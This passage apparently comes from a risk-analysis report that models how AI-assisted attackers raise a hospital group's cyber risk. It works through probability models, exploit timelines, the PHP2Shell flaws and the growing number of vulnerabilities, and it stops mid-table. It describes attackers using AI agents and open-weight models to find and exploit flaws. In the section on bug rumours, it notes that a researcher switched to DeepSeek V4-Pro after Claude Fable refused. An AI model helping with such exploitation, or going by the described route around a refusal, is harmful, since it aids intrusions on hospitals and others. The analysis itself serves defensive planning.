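Recorded attacks now support the first two rows, which no longer depend on forecasts or laboratory tests. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into hundreds of organisations, and nothing suggests that the model was among the best available. Even a model that does poorly on a cyber range, as V4-Pro did in July, may be good enough to attack hundreds of badly maintained servers.

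The group should keep planning for a gang with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though none of these cases involves that model. Moonshot published the weights only in November, and investigators usually report a campaign weeks or months after it begins.

The last row is the most uncertain. A state service with a stolen or secretly obtained model would probably save it for valuable targets and hide its use carefully, so the lack of a recorded attack is only weak evidence that no state has such a model. The group should therefore mark that row "unknown" rather than "unlikely".

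## Estimating risk when access is uncertain

The hospital group cannot leave a row marked "unknown" when it decides how much to spend on security. It needs a risk estimate that reflects its doubt about which tools attackers have. It can build much of that estimate with published methods, which break the risk into parts that people can estimate and show how much AI adds to each. But these methods assume that attackers have the AI, so the group itself has to add the uncertainty about access.

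### Four factors

The most detailed method comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, whose lead authors work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They define a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack, then multiply four factors to get the expected damage in a year:

**attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

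They modelled nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing emails to redirect a company's invoice payments, and in the most advanced, a leading state's service steals weapons designs. The others are data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

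The scenario closest to the hospital group's is ransomware against a company with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers first estimated the baseline risk, mostly from incident reports and industry surveys from before attackers widely used AI. They assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with each attempt having a 6.4% chance of success and each success causing about $0.8 million of damage. These figures imply about $102 million in damage a year across all victims. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom.

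The chance of success is low because the attack has many steps and every one of them has to work. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They put the chance of spreading through the network at 65%, of collecting the data at 90% and of locking the files at 80%. Nine steps could fail before the victim decides whether to pay, and an average success rate of 74% per step gives the whole attack about a 6.4% chance of success. If AI raised that average modestly, to 85%, the attack's chance of success would more than triple, to 23%.

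### From test scores to uplift

Nobody has data that link an AI model's test scores to the damage attackers do with it, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. They used two tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

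Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached took part. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. One scenario took 50 estimates per expert, so the panel covered only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented security specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

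The next step is to turn each estimate into a probability curve. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the researchers chose a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the hospital group thought a serious intrusion would most likely cost $20 million, but could cost anything from $5 million to $60 million, the average would be $24.2 million. The average is higher than the most likely cost because the highest estimate is $40 million above that cost, while the lowest is only $15 million below it.

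A computer then draws a value for each factor from its curve, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. Each repetition takes all its values from the same expert, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes a check on the baseline figures. Before sending twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer, the researchers secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that expert review catches bad baseline figures, but estimates of uplift are harder to check because they often concern models that do not yet exist.

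### Results in the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift:

- **Efficacy uplift** is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- **Volume uplift** is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it.
- **Target uplift** is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so the researchers looked for it by comparing scenarios with small and large targets.

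With the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimated risk was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both tests. The chance of success rose in all but two scenarios, and the number of attacks grew most for phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. Evidence of target uplift was weaker. AI did little to draw ransomware gangs towards large companies, but it seemed to draw more attackers towards large electricity networks.

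None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. The hospital group would therefore be unwise to judge AI's effect only by counting attacks, since attacks could also become more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the best models of 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated specialists argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But part of the reduction came from how they expressed their uncertainty. They often replaced baseline estimates that had a long tail of very high values with a narrower range, which lowered the average even where they expected little change in the attacks.

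For ransomware against small companies, the human panel estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated panel did, in places more than ten times as large. The two panels roughly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated specialists gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

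Even the simulated specialists' estimates were very uncertain. For the same ransomware scenario with 2025 models, their 5th and 95th percentiles were about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a nearly 200-fold difference. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider them more useful for comparisons. The 2025 figures also predate Claude Mythos Preview and its successors.

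### A risk model for worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the damage from worms that destroy or lock data. Both work at GovAI, which researches AI governance.

They argue that the main obstacle to such a worm is the need for what they call an elite exploit, one that requires no action by the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator control, and works on software that runs on more than ten million systems. Few people can write one, but many would probably be willing to use one, since individual hackers regularly released damaging worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker.

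Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply capability (the chance that its members could launch such a worm) by willingness (the chance that at least one of them would do so if able). The chance of at least one attack is then

**P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

where each p is one class's chance of attacking that year. With only two classes, at 10% and 20%, the result would be 28%. Adding them would give 30%, because it would count the years in which both attack twice. Multiplying P by the damage from a worm gives the expected damage from the first major attack. The researchers left later attacks out because the first might lead organisations to improve their security or inspire imitators.

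One study compared a world with no further progress in AI to one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit within three months. It assumed there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so at least 2,500 would gain the ability. The expected damage from the first worm rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year. When security experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk directly, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

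The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second, only four of whom were security experts. It is also dated, as the median respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would be enough, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be that good.

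Halstead and Righetti deliberately made their worm model much simpler than Murray and colleagues' method. They argue that when data are scarce, simple models often forecast at least as well as complex ones and make it easier to see which assumptions drive the results. Their model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, though they say in hindsight that including one might have been better. It also leaves out worms that change their own code as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an AI-driven worm that adapts to the machines it encounters, so the total risk from worms could be higher than the model's estimate.

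### What the two models assume about access

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have "complete access" to the AI model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. The researchers considered adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. They left it out because attackers could still bypass 2025 safeguards, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

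Halstead and Righetti assume by default that a developer has released the model's weights with no safeguards. They also asked respondents about two alternatives. In the first, the developer keeps the model closed, with safeguards. In the second, the developer gives selected defenders an unrestricted version four months before releasing the weights. The median respondent thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months, which is the lower end of AISI's July estimate of the diffusion lag, would be long enough to fix the flaws.

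These assumptions suit an AI developer that wants to know how much harm a model could do if attackers had it. A hospital group also needs to know how likely attackers are to have it. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by that probability, but this gives only the risk from one AI model. A gang that cannot get the best model will use a weaker one or attack without AI, and the hospital group has to count those attacks too.

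### Adding access states to the calculation

The hospital group can include every possibility by estimating the risk in each access state and weighting it by the probability of that state:

**total risk = sum over all access states of (probability of the state × risk in that state)**

The states must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The group can meet both conditions if it classifies attackers by the best tool they can use. Anyone can download a strong model, so the first state below covers attackers who have not managed to run one, perhaps because they lack the hardware or the skill.

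The numbers in this example are invented. To estimate the risk in each state, the group multiplies the number of serious attempts it expects in a year by the chance that each one succeeds. This overstates the chance of an intrusion because it counts a year with two successes twice, but the difference is small here.

| Access state | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Annual chance of a serious intrusion | Probability of the state | Contribution |
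|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable AI | 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.30 | 1.2% |
| Current open-weight models | 4 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Unmonitored use of a model equal to the best restricted one | 5 | 4% | 20% | 0.15 | 3.0% |
| **Total** | | | | **1.00** | **9.7%** |

If a serious intrusion costs $20 million, the expected loss is 9.7% of that, or $1.94 million a year. In most years the group would lose nothing, but in a year with a serious intrusion it would lose about $20 million.

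A group that assumed controls would keep capable AI away from attackers would use only the first row and estimate 4%, or $0.8 million a year, which is less than half the estimate from all the rows. Most of the difference comes from open-weight models. If the group were certain that attackers could not get a model equal to the best restricted one, and moved that state's 0.15 probability to the second row, the total would still be 8.2%, or $1.64 million. So even a vendor's perfect control over its best model would remove only a small part of the added risk in this example.

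### Adding time

The probabilities in the table will not stay the same all year. Suppose that a developer releases a new closed model on the first day of the group's planning year, and that an open-weight model of equal ability follows 5.5 months later, the middle of AISI's July estimate. If attackers are in the second access state until then and in the third afterwards, the average risk for the year is

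**(5.5 × 10% + 6.5 × 20%) ÷ 12 ≈ 15.4%**

or about $3.1 million. Each month by which the open-weight model arrives earlier or later changes the expected loss by about $167,000. With a lag of three months the average is 17.5%, and with ten months it is 11.7%.

Part of the lag has often passed before the planning year begins. The middle of the expected range for the arrival of an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra is early April 2027. If the planning year starts in January, the group would have little more than three months at the lower risk, and the average risk for the year would be about 17%.

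These averages assume that every attacker moves to the new model on the day it comes out. In practice some would take months to get it working and others would never use it. The group could instead keep the probabilities from the table for the first 5.5 months, then change them to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The risk would rise from 9.7% to 14.8% after the release and average about 12.5% over the year, or $2.5 million. This is more realistic, but the group would have to guess how quickly attackers would adopt the model.

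### Which inputs matter most

To find out which guesses deserve more research, the group can change one input at a time while keeping the others fixed. The ranges below are also invented. When the probability of one state changes, the second state's probability changes by the opposite amount to keep the total the same.

| Input | Range tried | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious intrusion | $5 million to $60 million | $0.5 million to $5.8 million |
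| Risk with current open-weight models | 5% to 15% | $1.4 million to $2.5 million |
| Risk with a model equal to the best restricted one | 12% to 40% | $1.7 million to $2.5 million |
| Probability of the third state | 0.05 to 0.40 | $1.7 million to $2.4 million |
| Probability of the first state | 0.10 to 0.50 | $1.7 million to $2.2 million |
| Risk without capable AI | 2% to 8% | $1.8 million to $2.2 million |

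The cost of an intrusion matters most, because the expected loss is proportional to it and the group is very unsure of it. Using the average of $24.2 million instead of the best guess of $20 million raises the expected loss to about $2.3 million. The group can improve this estimate without knowing anything about AI, for example by working out what two weeks of cancelled operations would cost.

The risk from models that anyone can download ranks next, because the group thinks this state of access is the most likely. Better information about how its defences hold up against such a model would therefore be more useful than a better guess about whether a gang has a stolen copy of a restricted one. The order could change with wider or narrower ranges, so the group should choose the ranges before it sees the results.

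### Why attackers can hit many organisations in the same year

Access to AI affects many of the estimates at once. If a better model makes attacks both more frequent and more likely to succeed, the group must work out the risk in each state before averaging. In the hospital example, averaging the attempts and the chances of success separately, then multiplying the averages, would give 9.1% instead of 9.7%. The result is too low because the years with the most attempts are also the years in which each attempt is most likely to succeed.

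The error can be much larger when someone adds up the risk to many organisations. A stolen account might help only one gang, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, any attacker can use them against any organisation. If a health ministry or an insurer is responsible for 100 organisations like the hospital group, the risk would then rise at all of them together.

The next table compares two ways of calculating the number of serious intrusions among the 100 organisations. The first treats each organisation as having a separate 9.7% risk. The second assumes that all of them face attackers in the same access state, and keeps the invented probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 for the three states. For simplicity, each organisation can suffer at most one serious intrusion a year.

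| Intrusions among 100 organisations | Separate risks | Shared access state |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Number exceeded in fewer than one year in 20 | 15 | 22 |
| Chance of 20 or more in a year | 0.14% | 8.2% |

Both columns have the same average, so the expected loss is $194 million a year in each. But a year with at least 20 intrusions, and losses of at least $400 million, is about 60 times as likely when the organisations share an access state. An insurer relying on the first column would expect such a year about once in 700 years, whereas the second column implies about once in 12.

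Even the second column may be too optimistic, because it treats the organisations as independent once the access state is fixed. Many of them run the same software, so a single exploit can reach a large number at once, as in the PaperCut campaign.

This calculation affects the hospital group's own expected loss only if an intrusion costs the group more when others suffer one too. That is quite likely, because nearby hospitals that are also offline cannot take its patients, and the specialists who restore damaged systems may be busy elsewhere. The group could allow for this by using a higher cost in the third row than in the first.

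In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend placing a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, above all the steps it affects, so that those steps change together in each simulated draw. An access state can be placed there too. They acknowledge that their method does not capture every dependency, such as the tendency of a higher chance of success to attract more attackers. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

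Halstead and Righetti's formula also treats the five classes of attacker as independent. This assumption causes less error here, because the researchers fix the AI scenario before they calculate, so all the classes already have the same tools. But the formula still ignores other shared causes, such as a war, which could make several states more willing to release a worm at the same time.

### Is it better to leave the probabilities out?

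One objection is that the group made up the probabilities 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, so a result of 9.7% gives a false impression of precision. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that people tend to put too much weight on numbers, and that a single figure can mislead when experts disagree.

But a group that leaves the probabilities out is still guessing. If it bases its estimate on attackers without capable AI, it has in effect given that state a probability of 1 and the other two a probability of zero. Those numbers are also invented, and they are much harder to defend now that attackers have used an open-weight model against hundreds of organisations. If the group writes down 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, a colleague can at least ask why the last number isn't 0.40, and work out that the change would add $0.5 million to the expected loss.

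Estimates that use words such as "unlikely" avoid false precision but are hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing visible happens, people know to review the model. They would have no such signal if it had predicted only that damage would rise "significantly". Numbers also let analysts revise the estimate systematically as evidence arrives.

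The objection is a good reason to report ranges. If the group varies the probabilities of the first and third states together, within the limits in the earlier table, the risk ranges from 7.5% to 13.4% and the expected loss from $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year. If the group doesn't trust itself to give any probabilities, it can still say that the risk lies between 4% and 20%, the values in the lowest and highest rows, and that the expected loss is between $0.8 million and $4 million a year.

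A range is more useful than a single number when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, or when a decision would change within the range. If a defence is worth buying when the expected loss is $0.8 million a year, it is also worth buying when the loss is $4 million, so the group need not argue about the probabilities. A single number is more convenient for ranking risks or adding them to a budget, if the group used the same method for all of them. The group should then round the 9.7% to "about 10%" and keep the range beside it.

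## The time between finding a flaw and attacking it

An attack through a software flaw can succeed only if it happens before the hospital group fixes the flaw. The group's risk table gives each access state a single chance of success for the whole year, but that chance depends on how quickly attackers exploit each new flaw and how quickly the group fixes it. AI speeds up some parts of this work much more than others.

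### The stages of the race

The process usually begins when a researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes and tests a patch, then releases it and discloses the flaw, usually on the same day. Every customer then has to install the patch. An attacker can learn of the flaw at any stage, by finding it independently, hearing about it before it is disclosed or working it out from the patch.

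An organisation's exposed period is the time when an attacker has a working exploit and the organisation has not installed the patch. It can begin before the patch exists.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searching the code | Checking that a finding is real |
| Preparing the patch | Drafting a fix | Testing it and agreeing on a release date |
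| Writing an exploit | Comparing versions, writing code, trying it out | Adapting it to differently configured targets |
| Installing the patch | Listing the affected machines | Testing, downtime and approval from equipment makers |

AI shortens the attacker's stages more than it shortens the last stage, installing the fix, because an attacker can safely crash a test copy of the software while a hospital can't risk crashing its record system. Fixing a flaw also tends to take longer when the software has many separate installations. When researchers reported a flaw that let users run commands on GitHub's servers, the company fixed its own service within six hours, according to tl;dr sec, but customers who ran GitHub's software on their own machines had to upgrade it themselves.

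### Mandiant's falling average

Time to exploit is the number of days from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figures, but it counts from the release of the patch rather than disclosure.

Mandiant found that the average time between finding a flaw and attacking it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. AlgeriaTech gives Mandiant's 2024 average as minus one day, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025.

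AI can't explain most of this fall, because the average had already dropped by 58 of the 70 days by 2023, when no AI model could reliably write exploits. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. He links the negative average to spies who attack network equipment such as routers, where security software usually can't run. The series ends before Claude Mythos Preview, so it contains no evidence about the models that most concern the hospital group.

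Individual flaws can differ widely from the average. If attackers used one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 29 days after theirs, the average would be minus seven days, yet prompt patching would have preceded the attacks on two of the three. The average can be negative only if it includes zero-days, so anyone comparing years should check that Mandiant treated zero-days the same way throughout.

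Even for a single zero-day, the figure records only the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more after it. A hospital that patched quickly would have been safe from the later three.

Better detection can lower the average as well, because investigators who run more decoy machines will notice attacks sooner. And the average covers only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited.

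Patching speed is also irrelevant to many break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running but accounted for only 32% of intrusions. Most of the rest began in other ways, such as with a deceptive phone call.

### How much faster patching helps

A simple model shows what a shorter time to exploit means for defenders. Suppose that half of the systems still lacking a patch install it in every period of *h* days, the half-life. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is then

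**exposed share = (1/2)^(t/h)**

If half of the remaining unpatched systems are patched every 30 days, 89% are still exposed after five days and 23% after 63 days. So if the time to exploit fell from 63 days to five and patching habits stayed the same, nearly four times as many systems would be exposed when attacks began. If half were patched every three days instead, 31% would be exposed after five days.

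The exposed share also gives the average number of days a system spends unpatched while attacks are under way. If attacks begin after the patch is released, this average is the half-life divided by 0.693, multiplied by the share still exposed when they begin. If attacks begin a week before the patch is released, each system is exposed for those seven days plus the time it takes to install the patch.

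| Attacks begin | Exposed at that point, 30-day half-life | Average exposed days | Exposed at that point, 3-day half-life | Average exposed days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 23% | 10 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 days after the patch | 89% | 39 | 31% | 1.4 |
| 7 days before the patch | 100% | 50 | 100% | 11 |

Faster patching is still worthwhile when attacks begin before the patch is released. If they begin a week before, cutting the half-life from 30 days to three removes 77% of the exposure, compared with 96% if they begin five days after. The hospital's staff cannot shorten the seven days of exposure before the release by patching faster.

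The half-life may be longer than 30 days. Analytics Drift cites the security firm Edgescan's finding that organisations took 74 days on average to fix a serious flaw, which corresponds to a half-life of about 51 days. At that pace, 93% of systems would still be exposed after five days. The model also assumes that everyone patches eventually, but Analytics Drift reports that companies with more than 1,000 employees never fix 45% of their vulnerabilities.

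If the hospital group's staff always install a patch 30 days after its release, the record system is vulnerable to that flaw until then and safe from it afterwards, so the 30-day deadline is not a half-life. Attacks that begin 63 days after release come too late to affect the system. If they begin five days after release, the system is exposed to them for 25 days, and if they begin a week before release, for 37 days.

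These figures measure how long systems are exposed, but the group still has to estimate whether anyone will attack them. The first known attack may hit one government office on another continent, and attacks on hospitals may follow weeks later or never. In the PaperCut campaign, the mass attacks began five days after the emergency patch, although somebody had been exploiting the flaws before the patch.

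### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language researchers can identify. In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, found two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger run code on a web server. PHP's developers planned to disclose the flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, and release the patches on 21 October.

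*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that somebody tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they were disclosed. The attempt reached MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy machines. Amazon suspected a malicious attacker because the request came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, but did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. An insider could have leaked the details, or the attacker could have found the flaws independently.

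On 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum published some of the details. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they waited for the patches. By about 2 a.m. GMT the next day, 12 hours before the release, more exploits were reaching Amazon's decoys, apparently from several attackers. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions.

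Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. Amazon could not tell whether the early ones would have succeeded against real systems. The security firm CrowdSec recorded attempts from 1,187 internet addresses between 21 and 25 October, but half of those addresses sent only one request, and the known techniques need several. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) concludes that attackers were mostly testing, because no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation.

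The most serious known break-ins came a little later and took more preparation. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security firm Dream, which attributes the break-ins to a Chinese attacker. The attacker listed about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 by location and software version, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The PHP flaws alone did not give full control, so the attacker combined them with a flaw in Linux. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but Greig's account does not establish how much of the work the AI did.

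The time to exploit was minus four days if measured from the patch to the first known attempt, and about two days if measured to the firewall break-ins. A statement that attackers got to PHP before the fix is therefore incomplete unless it includes what they had achieved by then. Successful attacks could also have escaped notice, and a reliable exploit appears to exist. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unpublished one, which its chief executive says works on standard installations.

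Defenders lost time to ordinary problems. Website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell if it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). After installing the patch, they also had to restart any running programs, which otherwise kept using the old version. PHP's developers issued no patches for version 8.1 or earlier, so operators of those versions had to move to a newer one, which can break an old website. By the end of October no one had reported a successful attack on the popular website software WordPress, though more than 22.6 million PHP installations were potentially affected (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*).

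Attacks before disclosure are not new. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that Amazon's decoys also detected attempts to exploit a 2025 flaw in Citrix network equipment before its disclosure. AI may change how much attackers need to be told about a flaw before they can exploit it.

### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described what happened after developers shared a security patch for discussion. He would normally expect the discussion to take a few days and a release to follow within a week or two. But Willison (2026) reports that within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside the permitted folders. Madhavapeddy inferred that automated programs were watching public code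 for new patches.

He also tested how little information an attacker would need. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his finding that his own agents could locate the flaw before the public patch came out, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". A hint probably helps by narrowing the search. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, and a hint that let an attacker skip nine-tenths of such a search would bring the cost under $2,000.

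Faster exploit development undermines the usual way of handling serious flaws. OCaml's security team, for example, takes reports of them in private and can embargo them, keeping the details secret until a patch is ready. An embargo used to be effective even if some gossip got out, because someone who knew only that a program had a flaw somewhere still had a lot of work to do to produce an exploit. If agents can do that work quickly, every developer, tester and large customer who learns of a flaw early adds more risk than before.

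One expert's experience does not show how often this would work. Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers do, which would help him direct the agents and recognise a correct answer. The early requests may also have been partly a coincidence, because websites constantly receive automated probes for common types of flaw.

Attackers may not need a restricted model, though. 0dev's anonymous summary, *AI Coding Agents Can Now Weaponize Bug Rumors Within Minutes*, reports that Madhavapeddy used the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro after Claude Fable refused to help. If that is accurate, Anthropic's safeguards only made him switch models, and vendors' controls may have had the same effect on the Zhuhai operator.

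### More flaws than anyone can fix

By mid-November, the public catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Microsoft's monthly security release covered 118 flaws in May and 622 in July. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400, according to Krebs on Security.

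A larger volume of patches lengthens the exposed period even if nobody works more slowly. If the hospital group's staff could test 100 patches a month and 150 arrived each month, 300 would be waiting after six months, and a new patch at the back of the queue would wait three months. Staff can test urgent patches first only if they can tell which ones are urgent.

Software makers also have a backlog of flaws to fix. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. That share will rise, because some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may fix flaws before the ledger is updated. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model could also find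 the flaws that remain unfixed.

A team at Arizona State University ran into the same bottleneck. WeLiveSecurity reports that its benchmark was the 479 flaws that Mythos had found in the Linux kernel. Using older GPT models, the team found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 with a better workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes.

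These counts fit Epoch AI's June review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, although teams may check their findings to different standards. Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish how much the model helped in practice with finding them. People with a good workflow were already finding plenty of flaws with weaker models. If the strongest models help most with exploiting flaws, they make the backlog of known, unfixed flaws more dangerous even when they find no new ones.

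Flaws discovered by AI may also be more useful to attackers than other flaws. Google's analysis in September found that they were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). The models could be better at finding such flaws, or researchers could be telling them to look for the most serious flaws first. Either way, a hospital can't assume that the extra flaws are trivial.

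### Why attackers use so few flaws

VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a doubled total means that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, a total of 100,000 gives 1,400 exploited flaws, while the 2025 total gives fewer than 700.

The share may be low because most flaws are of little use to attackers. Many are in software that hardly anyone uses, require an account on the target system, or let an attacker do no more than crash a program. Attackers also need only one way in, and using a stolen password is often easier than exploiting a flaw. On this view, the share will stay low however easy exploits become to write, and the hospital group can safely concentrate on a few patches.

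The other explanation is that writing exploits used to take scarce, skilled labour, so attackers did it only for the most profitable flaws. AI now supplies some of that labour. Flaws that attackers used to ignore, perhaps in a laboratory system that a few hundred hospitals use, would then become worth attacking.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady when the number of flaws doubled. If attackers had only a fixed amount of labour, that share should have roughly halved. It could have held steady because a constant fraction of flaws is worth exploiting, or because AI roughly doubled what attackers could do. The count is also incomplete, because investigators miss some attacks and attackers may yet exploit flaws disclosed in November.

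The PHP attacks give some support to the labour explanation. The flaws were serious and affected a very large number of machines, yet the successful attacker had to adapt an exploit to particular versions of one firewall. Agents can do much of this work, as the four hours of preparation for the PaperCut campaign showed. But extra labour won't make a flaw useful if exploiting it gains an attacker nothing, so the share could rise severalfold and still be small.

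Even a small rise in the share of flaws exploited would matter to the hospital group. If 2,000 of the year's flaws affected software it runs (an invented figure), attackers somewhere would exploit 28 of them at a rate of 1.4%, and 100 at 5%. The group would not know in advance which ones, and a team that could handle 28 emergencies a year might not manage 100. The most informative warning would be more attacks on specialised software with few users, because the cost of labour used to deter attackers from exploiting its flaws.

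### Will the flaws run out?

Mass discovery of flaws could eventually make software safer. WeLiveSecurity's article, by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, suggests that discovery may peak and then decline. Human researchers could never have examined all the code written over 30 years, but AI might. Developers can also use the same models to check new software before they release it. Anscombe admits that this optimism may be misplaced.

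The number of flaws in a program falls only if its developers fix them faster than they add new ones. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and each year its maker fixes 30% of them and introduces 100 more. The total would drop to 800 after one year and 660 after two, then level off at about 333. If the maker introduced 300 a year instead, perhaps because AI helped it write code faster than it could check for flaws, the total would stay at 1,000.

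So far there is little sign that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out. The Arizona State researchers found more flaws each time they improved their method, so their first 300 were a small part of the total. Better models will probably keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. But the supply could plausibly decline within a few years for a well-maintained program such as a browser, whose maker can fix flaws quickly and update most users automatically.

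A hospital will benefit from a wave of discovered flaws much later than a browser user will. Its scanners may run an old operating system that no longer gets patches, so the discoveries only add to the flaws that attackers know about. Attackers can study the fixes for newer versions to learn where to look in the old ones.

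## Choosing defences before the uncertainty is settled

The hospital group has to set its security budget before it knows which models its attackers have. It can often choose well anyway, because quite different estimates of the attackers' access lead to the same choice. The group only has to judge whether its estimate is above or below the break-even point, where the better choice changes.

Suppose the group is considering two packages. Basic hardening means taking unneeded systems off the internet, patching the exposed ones faster, tightening logins and rehearsing recovery from backups. It costs $0.5 million a year and halves the expected loss. A full programme costs $1.0 million a year, adds separate networks and automatic containment, and cuts the expected loss by 80%. Without either package, the expected loss is $0.8 million a year if attackers have no capable AI and $4.0 million if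 they have broad access, meaning unmonitored use of a model equal to the best restricted one. All these figures are invented.

The table adds the price of each package to the loss that remains.

| Choice | Yearly cost, no capable AI | Yearly cost, broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $0.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Basic hardening | $0.9 million | $2.5 million |
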